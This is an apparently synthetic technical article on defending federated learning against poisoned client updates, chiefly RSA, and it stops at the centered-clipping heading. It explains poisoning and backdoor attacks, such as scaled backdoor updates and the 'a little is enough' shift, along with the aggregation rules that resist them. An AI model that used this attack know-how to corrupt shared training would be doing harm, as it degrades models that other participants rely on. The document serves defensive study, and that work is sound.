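# RSA, FLTrust and centered clipping: three defences against poisoned updates in federated learning

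## Federated training and poisoned model updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. A central server holds the model, and many clients, such as phones, hospitals or companies, train copies of it on their own data and send back only the result. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed and named the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They were thinking of phones, which hold photos and typed messages that make good training data but are often too private or too bulky to collect. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) lists some later users: Google for next-word prediction on its Android keyboard, the bank WeBank for credit risk, and more than ten drug companies for drug discovery.

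Because the data stays private, the server cannot check the clients' work. A client may be faulty, hijacked, or a fake registered by an attacker, and it can return any numbers. Much of the literature calls such a client Byzantine, a term from distributed computing that covers both faults and attacks. A plainer name is malicious client, in contrast to an honest client, which follows the training procedure.

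Three defences change how the server combines clients' updates. *RSA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2018) adds a penalty for disagreement between the clients' models and the server's. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) proposes centered clipping, which limits how far each client can move the new combined result from the last one. FLTrust (Cao and colleagues) weights clients by their agreement with a small dataset that the server collects itself.

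### One round of training

A round begins when the server sends the current global model, a vector of parameters $w$, to all clients or a random selection of them. Client $i$ starts from $w$ and runs stochastic gradient descent, a series of small steps that each lower the error on a batch of its own examples. This produces a local model $w_i$, and the client returns the model update $g_i = w_i - w$. The server then applies an aggregation rule, a formula that combines all the updates into one change $g$, and sets the global model for the next round to $w + \alpha g$, where $\alpha$ is the global learning rate.

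The standard rule is FedAvg, short for Federated Averaging. It averages the updates and gives each client a weight in proportion to its data:

$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|D_i|}{N}\, g_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of clients in the round, $|D_i|$ is the number of training examples on client $i$, and $N$ is their total across clients. Communication is the scarce resource on phones, so FedAvg has each client do a good deal of training before it sends an update. McMahan and colleagues found that this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with sending a single gradient (the direction of steepest increase in error) each time. *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026) still describes FedAvg as the most widely deployed rule, but not a robust one. Much of the theory of attack and defence deals with the simpler case in which each client sends only one gradient, computed at the current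 model.

### One client against the average

A weighted average has no protection against even one malicious client. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this in two lines. Suppose the attacker wants the server's result to be some vector $U$. With equal weights, the malicious client adds up the other clients' updates and sends

$$g_n = nU - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} g_i$$

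The honest updates cancel and the average is exactly $U$. The same attack works for any fixed non-zero weights. *RSA* describes a simpler version, in which the malicious client sends minus the sum of the other updates, so that the total is zero and the model stops changing. An attacker who cannot see the other updates can't set the average exactly, but can still move it far with one very large vector.

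A small example makes the scale visible. Take a model with two parameters, now at (0,0), and five clients with equal amounts of data.

| Client | Update | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Honest A | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 |
| Honest B | (0.8, −0.6) | 1 |
| Honest C | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Honest D | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 |
| Malicious M | (−29, 40) | 49.4 |

The mean of the four honest updates is (1.05, 0.2). The mean of all five is (−4.96, 8.16), which is about ten units away and has the opposite sign in the first parameter. An attacker who chose that mean as a target would get M's message from the formula above by multiplying the target by five and subtracting the honest sum, (4.2, 0.8).

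### The baseline rules

The natural fix is an aggregation rule that limits how far one extreme value can move the result. Four such rules are the usual baselines, and RSA, centered clipping and FLTrust were designed to improve on them.

- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value among the clients for each parameter separately.
- The trimmed mean sorts the clients' values for each parameter, drops the $k$ largest and the $k$ smallest, and averages the rest.
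- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.
- Krum picks one client's update, the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, where $f$ is the assumed number of malicious clients.

All four rules limit the effect of client M's update, giving results within half a unit of the honest mean. For the five updates, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum with $f = 1$ all give (0.8, 0.6), and the trimmed mean with $k = 1$ gives (0.73, 0.47).

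Blanchard and colleagues restricted Krum to near neighbours after showing that two colluding clients can defeat a rule that picks the update closest to all the others. One client sends a remote vector that shifts the centre of the whole group, and the other sends the shifted centre. Krum requires $2f + 2 < n$ for $f$ malicious clients out of $n$, and the trimmed mean requires a $k$ at least as large as the number of malicious clients, so both rules depend on a guess about that number. The geometric median needs no such guess, and according to *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) it withstands arbitrary corruption of up to half the total weight.

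These rules come with proofs. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) shows that, up to constants and logarithmic factors, the error of the trimmed mean grows no faster than $\alpha/\sqrt{n} + 1/\sqrt{nm}$, where $\alpha$ is now the malicious fraction, $m$ the number of clients and $n$ the number of examples on each. This is the best possible order. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) argued in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that the constants determine how well the rules work in practice, and their attacks raised error rates sharply without contradicting any theorem.

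### Kinds of poisoning

In data poisoning, a malicious client alters its training examples and then trains as usual. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term model poisoning for attacks in which the client also controls the training procedure and can rewrite the update before sending it. A model-poisoning attacker can reproduce any data-poisoning attack by training on the altered data and sending the resulting update. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 malicious participants to make a hidden behaviour work half the time with model poisoning, compared with 400 using data poisoning alone.

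Papers do not use the terms "data poisoning" and "model poisoning" consistently. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) lists them as separate classes, but its definition of data poisoning also includes altered model parameters. Anyone comparing results across papers should therefore check what the attacker could change.

Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack lowers overall accuracy until the model is useless. A targeted attack causes chosen errors on chosen inputs and leaves other outputs unchanged. Its usual form is a backdoor, which might make an image classifier label every car with a racing stripe as a bird. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, regard the backdoor as the more interesting threat. A server that tests its model will detect a collapse in accuracy and can start blocking clients, but a good backdoor barely changes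 test accuracy.

### What the attacker controls and knows

Most papers make similar assumptions about the server and the attacker. The server is not compromised and applies its aggregation rule correctly. The attacker controls some of the clients, which collude and may each send anything in any round. In the worst case, the attacker knows everything, including the aggregation rule and the honest updates of the current round. Fang and colleagues call this full knowledge and treat it as an upper bound on the threat, because an attacker rarely sees data stored on thousands of devices. Under partial knowledge, the attacker knows only the data and models on its own clients.

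Defences normally assume that fewer than half of the clients in a given round are malicious. This matters when the server samples clients. If 20% of a very large population is malicious and the server draws ten clients at random, half or more of the ten will be malicious in about 3% of rounds. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) had every client take part in every round to avoid this, so its results provide little evidence about deployments that sample clients.

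Papers differ on whether the same clients remain malicious throughout training. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) lets the set of malicious clients change from round to round. Karimireddy and colleagues assume the set is fixed, because they prove that no method can converge to the optimum if it can change. They suggest registering participants in advance to make this assumption hold.

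Defences in which the server sorts values or measures distances between clients' updates also require it to see the individual updates. Many deployments prevent this by using secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* computes the geometric median from secure averages alone, so Bagdasaryan and colleagues went too far in concluding that medians and similar rules are incompatible with secure aggregation.

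### The standard attacks

The attacks below recur throughout the literature on these defences. They differ mainly in what reaches the server.

- Label flipping is data poisoning: with $L$ classes, the client relabels class $l$ as $L - l - 1$, so that a handwritten 0 becomes a 9. The server receives the product of real training, usually an update of ordinary length with a partly wrong direction.
- Sign flipping reverses the client's own gradients. The server receives an update of roughly normal length that points the wrong way.
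- Large random noise, added to the update, gives the server a vector with no consistent direction and a long distance from the rest.
- A scaled backdoor update comes from training on examples with a hidden trigger, after which the client multiplies the result by a large factor so that it survives the averaging. The server receives a very long vector.
- "A little is enough" shifts every parameter by a small multiple of the honest clients' standard deviation. The server receives values that lie inside the honest spread.
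- Inner-product manipulation sends $-\epsilon$ times the honest mean from every malicious client. The server receives identical vectors that point backwards, short or long depending on $\epsilon$.
- The Krum attack and the Trim attack of Fang and colleagues search in each round for the updates that push the aggregate furthest against its proper direction. Against Krum the server receives a harmful update with close neighbours; against the trimmed mean and the median it receives values that shift the middle of each coordinate.

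Scaled backdoors are the most dramatic and the easiest to spot. Bagdasaryan and colleagues got 100% accuracy on the backdoor task with one malicious client in one round. But *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) notes that a server can detect scaled-up weights as outliers, and in its tests scaling by 5 or 10 improved the backdoor only slightly and reduced accuracy. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls replacing a nearly finished model in one shot less realistic than building up a backdoor over several rounds. To avoid detection, Bagdasaryan and colleagues also added a term to the malicious client's training objective that rewards looking normal.

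The attack in "A little is enough" uses only small changes. Suppose 24 of 50 clients are malicious. A majority is 26, so the attacker needs only two honest values to be further out than its own. If honest values follow a normal distribution, at least two will be beyond a shift of about 1.75 standard deviations with high probability, and the malicious value becomes the median. Where clients hold similar data, the attacker can estimate the mean and the spread from its own clients. Baruch and colleagues report that corrupting 20% of clients cut the accuracy of an image classifier by 50% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The shift is harmless in any one round but adds up over many, which is why Karimireddy and colleagues call such attacks time-coupled.

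Inner-product manipulation exploits a gap in the guarantees for the median and Krum. Their proofs bound the distance between the aggregate and the true gradient, but training depends on direction. Near the end of training, the true gradient is close to zero, so an aggregate can be near it and still point the opposite way. In a one-parameter example from Xie and colleagues, the honest gradients are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1. Two malicious clients send −4 and −2, which makes the median of all five −0.1, so the model steps in the wrong direction.

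Each attack by Fang and colleagues does the most damage to the rule it targets. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the Krum attack raised the error rate of a neural network trained with Krum from 0.11 to 0.75. Cao and colleagues later measured a rise from 0.10 to 0.90 with a different network and a different division of the data.

### Honest clients that look malicious

Client data is independent and identically distributed (IID) when every client's examples come from the same distribution, as if someone had shuffled the whole dataset and dealt it out. Each client's training error then equals, on average, the error over all clients' data. When the data is heterogeneous, this no longer holds. McMahan and colleagues treated heterogeneity as normal from the start, because the data on a phone reflects one person's habits, not other people's.

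The baseline rules assume that honest updates cluster together, and they treat any update far from the cluster as suspect. With heterogeneous data the honest updates spread out, and the server cannot reliably tell a client with unusual data from an attacker. In the example round, B and D are both honest, but their updates are at right angles to each other. C's update is twice as long as the others. Krum keeps A and discards B, C and D. If B is the only client whose users write in a minority dialect, a rule that discards B's update every round keeps the model from learning that dialect. A wider spread of honest updates also lets the "a little is enough" attack make larger changes without standing out.

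Li, Ngai and Voigt tested eight robust rules and found that all of them performed markedly worse on heterogeneous data, some failing even with no malicious client present. Robust rules can also fail on IID data when the classes are imbalanced. Karimireddy and colleagues made half of the MNIST examples one digit and a quarter another. Models trained with the median, the geometric median or Krum learned only those two digits, because gradients from the rarer digits always looked like outliers.

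### What each defence bounds

RSA, centered clipping and FLTrust each limit what one client can do, whether or not it is honest. RSA lets a client move each coordinate up or down only by a fixed amount, so M's −29 has the same effect as −0.1. In centered clipping, if M's update is farther than a set radius from the last aggregate, the server moves it in to that radius. In FLTrust, the server computes its own update on clean data, rescales every client's update to the same length, and gives no weight to those that point away from its own.

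## RSA: limiting each client with a penalty on disagreement

RSA, short for Byzantine-robust stochastic aggregation, changes the training objective. Li and colleagues give every client its own model, which may differ from the server's, and add a penalty for the difference. The penalty rises at the same rate however large the difference is, which limits what a malicious client can do.

### From agreement to a penalty

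Let $f_i(x)$ be the average loss of model $x$ on client $i$'s data, and let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of honest clients. The server also holds a regulariser $f_0$, usually a small multiple of the model's squared length. The ideal result is the joint optimum $x^*$, the single model that minimises $f_0(x) + \sum_{i\in\mathcal{R}} f_i(x)$.

The same problem can be written with a separate copy of the model for each party: $x_0$ for the server and $x_i$ for client $i$, with the requirement that $x_i = x_0$ for every honest client. RSA drops this requirement and puts a penalty in its place:

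$$\min_{x_0,\,x_i}\; f_0(x_0) + \sum_{i\in\mathcal{R}} \Big( f_i(x_i) + \lambda \lVert x_i - x_0 \rVert_1 \Big)$$

The $\ell_1$ norm $\lVert x_i - x_0 \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences over all parameters, and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. The absolute value has the same slope at a distance of 0.1 as at 29, so a client cannot pull harder on a parameter by sending a more distant value. Under a squared penalty, the pull would grow in proportion to the distance, and a malicious client could move the server's model anywhere by sending one far enough away.

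### The client and server updates

RSA minimises this objective with the subgradient method, which is gradient descent for functions with kinks. The absolute value has slope −1 below zero and +1 above it, and at zero any slope between −1 and 1 will do. The slope of the penalty is therefore $\lambda$ times the sign of the difference, taken for each parameter separately. With step size $\alpha$, and with $\nabla F(x_i, \xi_i)$ for the gradient on a random batch $\xi_i$ of the client's data, an honest client computes

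$$x_i \leftarrow x_i - \alpha\Big(\nabla F(x_i, \xi_i) + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(x_i - x_0)\Big)$$

and the server computes

$$x_0 \leftarrow x_0 - \alpha\Big(\nabla f_0(x_0) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{sign}(x_0 - x_i)\Big)$$

The server sums over all $n$ clients because it cannot distinguish honest clients from malicious ones. A malicious client may send any vector in place of $x_i$. One round goes as follows.

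1. The server sends its current model $x_0$ to every client, and every honest client sends its current model $x_i$ to the server.
2. The server compares each received model with its own, parameter by parameter, and applies its update.
3. Each honest client draws a batch of data, computes a gradient at its own model, and applies the client update.

Clients send models, not gradients. Unlike a FedAvg client, an RSA client never restarts from the server's model, so it has to keep its own between rounds. It also sends a message after every batch.

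### The example round

In the example round, we take each client's update as the difference $x_i - x_0$, with the server at (0,0), $\alpha\lambda = 0.1$ and sign(0) = 0. The regulariser has no effect because its gradient is zero at the origin. In the first parameter, four clients are above the server and M is below it, so the server moves by (4 − 1) × 0.1 = 0.3. In the second, A, D and M are above, B is below and C is level, so the server moves by (3 − 1) × 0.1 = 0.2. Its new position is (0.3, 0.2).

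Without M, the server's model would move to (0.4, 0.1). The attack shifts the result by 0.1 in each parameter, however large the entries in M's message are. The plain average of the same five updates was (−4.96, 8.16).

Honest clients face the same limit. C's value of 2 in the first parameter moves that parameter no further than D's 0.6 does, and five clients in full agreement can move a parameter by only 0.5 in a round. So $\alpha\lambda$ sets the speed of learning as well as the strength of the defence.

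Over many rounds, the signs preserve information about the size of a client's gradient, because each client keeps its own model. When training has nearly settled and a client's gradient at the server's model is smaller than $\lambda$, the client's model hovers around the server's. If the gradient is a third of $\lambda$, the client's model is below the server's about two thirds of the time and above it one third, so the average sign is −1/3. The average of what the server receives over these rounds is therefore the client's true gradient. If the gradient exceeds $\lambda$, the client's model stays on one side and its pull on the server's model is capped at $\lambda$.

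### The objective as a Huber loss

The same conclusion follows from the objective. Hold $x_0$ fixed and let a client choose its best $x_i$. Take a one-parameter client with loss $\frac{1}{2}(x-c)^2$, whose data favour the value $c$. If $x_0$ is within $\lambda$ of $c$, the best choice is $x_i = x_0$. If it is farther away, the best $x_i$ lies at distance $\lambda$ from $c$, on the side facing the server. Substituting this choice back leaves a function of the server's model alone:

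$$h(x_0) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}(x_0-c)^2 & \text{if } |x_0-c| \le \lambda \\ \lambda|x_0-c| - \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2 & \text{if } |x_0-c| > \lambda \end{cases}$$

This is the Huber loss, a standard tool of robust statistics. It is quadratic near the centre, like the squared error that the mean minimises, and linear far away, like the absolute error that the median minimises. In *Projected Penalty-Gradient Tracking for Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning*, Dong (2026) derives the general version for models with many parameters, where the penalty depends on the length of the whole difference $x_i - x_0$. Eliminating the client models leaves an objective in which each client's gradient has length at most $\lambda$.

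*A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Zhao, Yu and Wan, 2023) uses the Huber loss differently. It applies the loss to the gradients that arrive in one round and takes the minimiser as the aggregate. This aggregation rule belongs to the same family as the geometric median and does not keep client models between rounds.

### Choosing the penalty weight

A large enough $\lambda$ makes the penalty harmless when every client is honest. Li and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that the penalised problem has the same solution as the original one, with every model equal to $x^*$, if

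$$\lambda \ge \lambda_0 = \max_{i\in\mathcal{R}} \lVert \nabla f_i(x^*) \rVert_\infty$$

The norm on the right is the dual of the one in the penalty. For the $\ell_1$ penalty it is the largest absolute entry, so $\lambda_0$ is the largest absolute entry across all honest clients' gradients at the joint optimum $x^*$. At $x^*$, a client could still lower its own loss by moving its model to fit its own data better. The penalty can keep the model at $x^*$ only if its slope is at least as steep as the loss's.

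With IID data, all clients have the same loss, so their gradients at $x^*$ are equal. Together they balance the small gradient of the regulariser, so each is small and $\lambda_0$ is close to zero. With heterogeneous data, individual gradients can be large and still cancel when summed, so the required $\lambda$ grows with heterogeneity.

A large $\lambda$ also gives each malicious client more force. In their Theorem 2, Li and colleagues bound the expected squared distance between the models and the optimum of the penalised problem. With a step size that shrinks as $1/k$, the bound after $k$ rounds has one part that shrinks as $1/k$ and another that stays, proportional to

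$$\Delta_2 = \frac{\lambda^2 q^2 d}{\epsilon}$$

Here $q$ is the number of malicious clients, $d$ is the number of parameters, and $\epsilon$ is a constant that must be smaller than a measure of the regulariser's curvature. Doubling either $\lambda$ or $q$ quadruples this remaining error.

An example with four honest clients, each with one parameter, shows the conflict. Their losses are $\frac{1}{2}(x-c)^2$ with centres $c$ = 1, 2, 3 and 6, and there is no regulariser. The joint optimum is the mean, 3. The gradients there are 2, 1, 0 and −3, so $\lambda_0 = 3$. A malicious client that always sends a value far below the rest adds a constant downward pull of $\lambda$.

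| Penalty weight λ | Server's optimum, no attacker | Server's optimum, one attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.5 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the result is biased even without an attacker, because the client centred at 6 can pull with a force of only 1. The client models also disagree, ending at 2, 2.5, 2.5 and 5. At $\lambda = 3$ the bias disappears, as Theorem 1 predicts. Raising $\lambda$ further to 10 doesn't improve the result without an attacker, and it moves the result under attack from 2 to 0.5.

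In this example the attacked optimum is 2, the median of the five values including the malicious one, for every $\lambda$ up to 4. For larger $\lambda$ it equals $3 - \lambda/4$, which falls without limit as $\lambda$ grows. With $q$ such attackers and a large enough $\lambda$ it is $3 - q\lambda/4$, so the squared error is $q^2\lambda^2/16$, which has the $\lambda^2 q^2$ form of the theorem.

Li and colleagues recommend setting $\lambda$ somewhat below $\lambda_0$, which slightly reduces agreement but also reduces the error under attack. The server can't calculate $\lambda_0$ because it depends on honest clients' gradients at an unknown optimum. Dong computed the corresponding threshold offline for ten honest clients with very uneven shares of the ten classes. It ranged from 1.05 to 1.68 on MNIST and from 2.09 to 4.54 on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Dong's own two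 algorithms did best in tuning with a $\lambda$ of 0.5, between about a ninth and a half of the threshold.

That choice moves the server's optimum away from the joint optimum, even with no attack. On MNIST, the distance between them was 0.34 to 0.62 with the uneven data and 0.02 to 0.04 when the classes were spread almost evenly. An operator who tunes $\lambda$ on shuffled data may therefore greatly underestimate the bias in deployment.

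### What the proofs assume

The theorems of Li and colleagues rest on three assumptions:

- Each client's loss and the server's regulariser are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount and so have a single minimum.
- Their gradients change smoothly, at a bounded rate.
- The random gradients on each client have bounded variance, and each client draws its batches independently from a distribution that does not change.

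These conditions fit least squares and logistic regression with a squared-length regulariser. Dong notes that the strong convexity condition applies to each client separately, so a client whose data do not determine every parameter needs its own regularising term.

Neural networks are the main case that the convergence results above do not cover, because their losses have many minima and saddle points. The limit of $\alpha\lambda$ per parameter per client still holds, since it follows from the update formula alone. But limiting each step does not guarantee that training ends at a good model.

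RSA does not assume that the clients' data is IID or that the server knows how many clients are malicious, though both assumptions are common. The proofs don't require an honest majority either, but the guarantee is of little practical use without one. With five attackers against the four honest clients of the example and $\lambda = 1$, the attackers' total pull of 5 exceeds the honest maximum of 4. Without a regulariser, the server's model then decreases without limit. With the regulariser $f_0(x) = 0.005x^2$, it stops at −100, so the error is bounded, as the theorem guarantees, but the model is useless.

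The bounds are also very loose. Li and colleagues' experiments used a step size that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{k}$, for which the remaining error in the objective is at most $\Delta_2/2$. For one of their tests, with $\lambda = 0.07$, eight malicious clients, about 7,840 parameters and a regulariser with curvature 0.01, this bound is more than 120,000. An untrained model with all parameters at zero has a total loss of only about 28 over the twelve honest clients.

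The reason is that the proof relies on the regulariser alone to resist the attackers, while in the example above most of the resistance comes from the honest clients' losses. Dong's later bound for a smoothed penalty is $\lambda^2 q^2/\delta_0$, where $\delta_0$ is the regulariser's curvature. It has no factor for the number of parameters. In Dong's own setting it is at most 10, while an untrained model has a loss of 23. These results indicate how the error grows with $\lambda$ and $q$, but they are a poor guide to its size.

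### The 2019 experiments

Li and colleagues presented RSA at the AAAI conference in 2019 and tested it on MNIST. They trained a softmax regression model, a linear classifier with one score per digit. Twenty client processes ran on one desktop computer, and four or eight of them were malicious. They compared RSA with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) without attackers.

| Test | Malicious clients | λ | Initial step size | Result for RSA |
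|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0.1 | 0.003 | Close to SGD, with the geometric median; Krum and median clearly worse |
| Same value: every entry is 100 | 4 or 8 | 0.07 | 0.001 | Close to SGD without attackers, with the geometric median |
| Sign flipping, scaled by 4 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.001 | Similar to the geometric median; median slightly worse |
| Sign flipping, scaled by 4 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.0003 | Same as with four |
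| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 10,000 | 4 or 8 | 0.07 | 0.002 | Similar to the geometric median; better than median and Krum |

These results show that RSA can match the geometric median on IID data with much less computation. In a timed run of 5,000 iterations, RSA, whose only extra work is taking signs, took slightly longer than plain SGD and less time than Krum. The geometric median was the slowest.

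The attacks were weak by later standards. Even undefended SGD withstood the same-value attack, because adding one constant to every weight raises all ten digit scores equally and leaves the prediction unchanged. Huge Gaussian noise is the easiest case for RSA, since the server's comparison reduces it to random signs.

The table also shows that Li and colleagues retuned $\lambda$ and the step size from test to test. For sign flipping, they cut $\lambda$ by a factor of seven when the number of malicious clients doubled. They also tuned the step sizes of the competing rules by hand. An operator who doesn't know which attack is coming can't tune these settings for it, so the results are closer to what RSA can achieve with ideal settings than to what it would achieve with fixed ones.

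Some of the robustness comes from small steps. With $\lambda = 0.07$ and a step size of $0.001/\sqrt{k}$ in round $k$, eight malicious clients can move any one parameter by at most about 0.08 in total over 5,000 rounds, and all twenty clients together can move it by only about 0.2. These limits grow with the square root of the number of rounds, so attackers can move a parameter further in a longer run.

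#### Heterogeneous data

RSA's most favourable result came when the data were split by digit, with two clients sharing the examples of each digit. Every malicious client sent an exact copy of one honest client's message. The malicious clients' own data were lost, so with four malicious clients, two digits were missing and the best possible accuracy was about 0.8. With eight, it was about 0.6.

With four malicious clients, Krum failed and RSA did better than the median and the geometric median. With eight, all three baselines failed and RSA came close to the best possible accuracy. Nine of the twenty messages were then identical, and those three rules favour tight clusters. In RSA, each of the nine still had only a limited pull on the server's model. These tests used $\lambda = 0.5$, seven times the usual value in the IID tests, which is consistent with $\lambda_0$ growing as the data become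 more heterogeneous.

#### The choice of norm

RSA also works with other $\ell_p$ norms in the penalty. With the $\ell_2$ norm, the ordinary length, each client pulls the server's model straight towards its own with a force of $\lambda$. In the example round this gives (0.26, 0.16), compared with (0.32, 0.08) without M. With the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures only the largest difference, each client pulls only on the parameter where its model and the server's differ most.

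Li and colleagues found that the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ versions were about equally accurate, and that both were more accurate than the $\ell_\infty$ version. The $\ell_\infty$ version needs a very large $\lambda$ to bring the models together, which raises the error. The honest clients' models were closest to each other under $\ell_2$.

A value of $\lambda$ chosen for one norm can't be reused for another. The same-value test used 0.07 for $\ell_1$, 1.2 for $\ell_2$ and 20 for $\ell_\infty$. An $\ell_1$ client can apply its 0.07 to all 7,840 parameters at once, which gives a pull of length 6.2. In that test, it could therefore move the server about five times as far as an $\ell_2$ client could.

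### Later versions

#### Signs, privacy and neural networks

Since the server uses only the sign of each difference, clients need to send only the signs. In *Bridging Differential Privacy and Byzantine-Robustness via Model Aggregation*, Zhu and Ling (2022) had clients add randomness before sending one sign per parameter. This was meant to provide differential privacy, a formal limit $\epsilon$ on how much a message can reveal about the data behind it. In the simpler of their two schemes, a client flips each sign with a fixed probability. They tested values from $\epsilon = 1.38$ down to 0.2, which correspond to flip probabilities from 20% to 45%.

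Their analysis also extends RSA to weakly convex losses, which become convex after adding a large enough quadratic term. If gradients are bounded, the method approaches a point where the penalised objective is nearly flat, up to an error of order $\lambda^2\big(b^2 + (1-\gamma)^2(r^2+r)\big)$. Here $b$ and $r$ are the numbers of malicious and honest clients, and $\gamma$ is the probability that a sign is left unflipped. With no flipping, the method is plain RSA and the error has the familiar order $\lambda^2 b^2$. The weakly convex result is weaker than the convex theorem, because a nearly flat point may be a poor model and the result doesn't guarantee that the clients agree.

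Zhu and Ling tested RSA on small neural networks. On MNIST they used 30 clients and a network with two layers of 50 neurons. On CIFAR-10 they used 20 clients and a convolutional network with about 368,000 parameters. The attacks were Gaussian noise on IID data and copied messages on partly heterogeneous data. RSA and its private version performed similarly, while the geometric median and SignSGD, which aggregates the signs of gradients, failed on the heterogeneous data. Only 10% of the clients were malicious on each dataset, and neither attack was designed specifically against RSA.

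Two of the paper's claims need care, the first being that privacy noise and attacks affect learning separately. Flipping weakens an honest client's average pull, but a malicious client can choose not to flip. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, honest pulls shrink to a tenth on average, so even if all 27 honest clients in the MNIST test agree about a parameter, their combined pull averages 2.7 units against 3 from the attackers. Neither attack in the tests exploited this.

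The second is the privacy guarantee for sign flipping. Its proof compares the probabilities of a single sign, but a message contains one sign for every parameter. The privacy losses of independent flips add up, so the guarantee for a whole message can be far weaker.

#### Gradual pulls

A sign has full strength even when two models differ by a hair. Lin, Li and Ling (2021), in *Stochastic Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that a malicious client can therefore bias training with a message that is only slightly altered. They keep the RSA objective but solve it by another method, known as ADMM. Each client sends a running pull $\eta_i$ in place of its model. It increases or decreases this pull in proportion to the current disagreement and cuts every entry off at $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$:

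$$\eta_i \leftarrow \mathrm{proj}_{[-\lambda,\lambda]}\Big(\eta_i + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(x_i - x_0)\Big)$$

Here $\beta$ is a positive constant. Small disagreements now produce small changes, and the server can reject any entry outside the permitted range. For strongly convex losses, the method converges at a rate of $1/k$ to a neighbourhood whose size depends on the number of malicious clients.

A client can briefly exceed the cap. The server applies twice the new pull minus the previous one, so a client that switches from $-\lambda$ to $\lambda$ can push with $3\lambda$ in a single round. Over many rounds, however, its average push cannot stay above $\lambda$.

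#### Networks without a server

The penalty also works without a central server, when each client exchanges models only with its neighbours. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization over Static and Time-Varying Networks* (2020) penalises differences between neighbouring clients' models and applies the same kind of subgradient step, on both fixed networks and networks whose links change.

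Peng, Li and Ling (2023) observed in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Stochastic Gradient Noise-Independent Learning Error* that much of the remaining error comes from the randomness of the batches. They added two variance-reduction methods, which correct each noisy gradient using stored gradients or occasional full gradients, so that the final error no longer depends on that noise.

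Decentralised training makes $\lambda$ harder to set. *Prox-DBRO-VR* (2023) gives a minimum penalty weight that plays the same role as $\lambda_0$. The formula for this minimum contains the largest honest gradient, the number of honest clients to the power 3/2, and the square root of the number of links between them. On a large network, a weight that meets this minimum may be so high that the penalty offers little protection.

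#### Compressed messages and results from 2026

Sending a full model after every batch uses a lot of bandwidth. Dong cites an earlier method, C-RSA, that combines RSA with compressed messages for non-convex losses and heterogeneous data. In Dong's method, each honest client sends only selected parts of the change in its pull, such as the largest, and the server keeps a running total for each client.

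Compression would let a malicious client build up an unlimited total from many messages, so the server shrinks any total longer than $\lambda$ to length $\lambda$. When Dong removed this step, accuracy on MNIST under a large inner-product attack fell from 87% to 3%.

Dong's experiments also test the $\ell_2$ version of RSA, again with softmax regression. Ten honest clients held uneven shares of the classes, and two clients were malicious. The attackers sent a vector as far as possible in the direction opposite the honest average, but its distance from any honest vector could not exceed the largest distance between two honest vectors. Each method had six candidate settings, chosen without reference to this attack and then fixed. The figures are mean test accuracy (%) over 20 runs.

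| Method | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attack | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (ℓ2) | 88.5 | 85.8 | 78.2 | 73.7 |
| Geometric median | 88.9 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 74.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 89.4 | 81.1 | 76.8 | 70.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 81.3 | 65.7 | 72.4 | 63.6 |
| Krum | 80.4 | 65.9 | 68.2 | 59.9 |
| Dong's compressed method | 88.6 | 88.5 | 78.5 | 78.4 |

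This is better evidence for RSA than the 2019 tests, because the settings stayed fixed and the attack was subtler. RSA lost 2.7 points on MNIST and 4.5 on Fashion-MNIST. It did much better than Krum and the median, and about as well as the geometric median, which was better on one dataset and worse on the other.

The compressed method's lead is harder to interpret. With the same objective and $\lambda$, it reached 88.5% under attack on MNIST, while a version that sent full messages reached 86.0%. Dong cautions that an attack may not be equally strong against different message formats, so some of the gain may come from a weaker attack.

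Compression cut each honest client's uploads over 2,000 rounds from 120 to 15 MiB, but the server still sent out its full model every round, so total traffic in both directions was 135 MiB per client. A related penalty method that runs 20 local steps between exchanges used 12 MiB in total and reached 85.3% accuracy under the same attack on MNIST. Dong's guarantees require strongly convex losses, and extending them to neural networks remains future work.

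## Centered clipping: limiting each client's distance from the last aggregate

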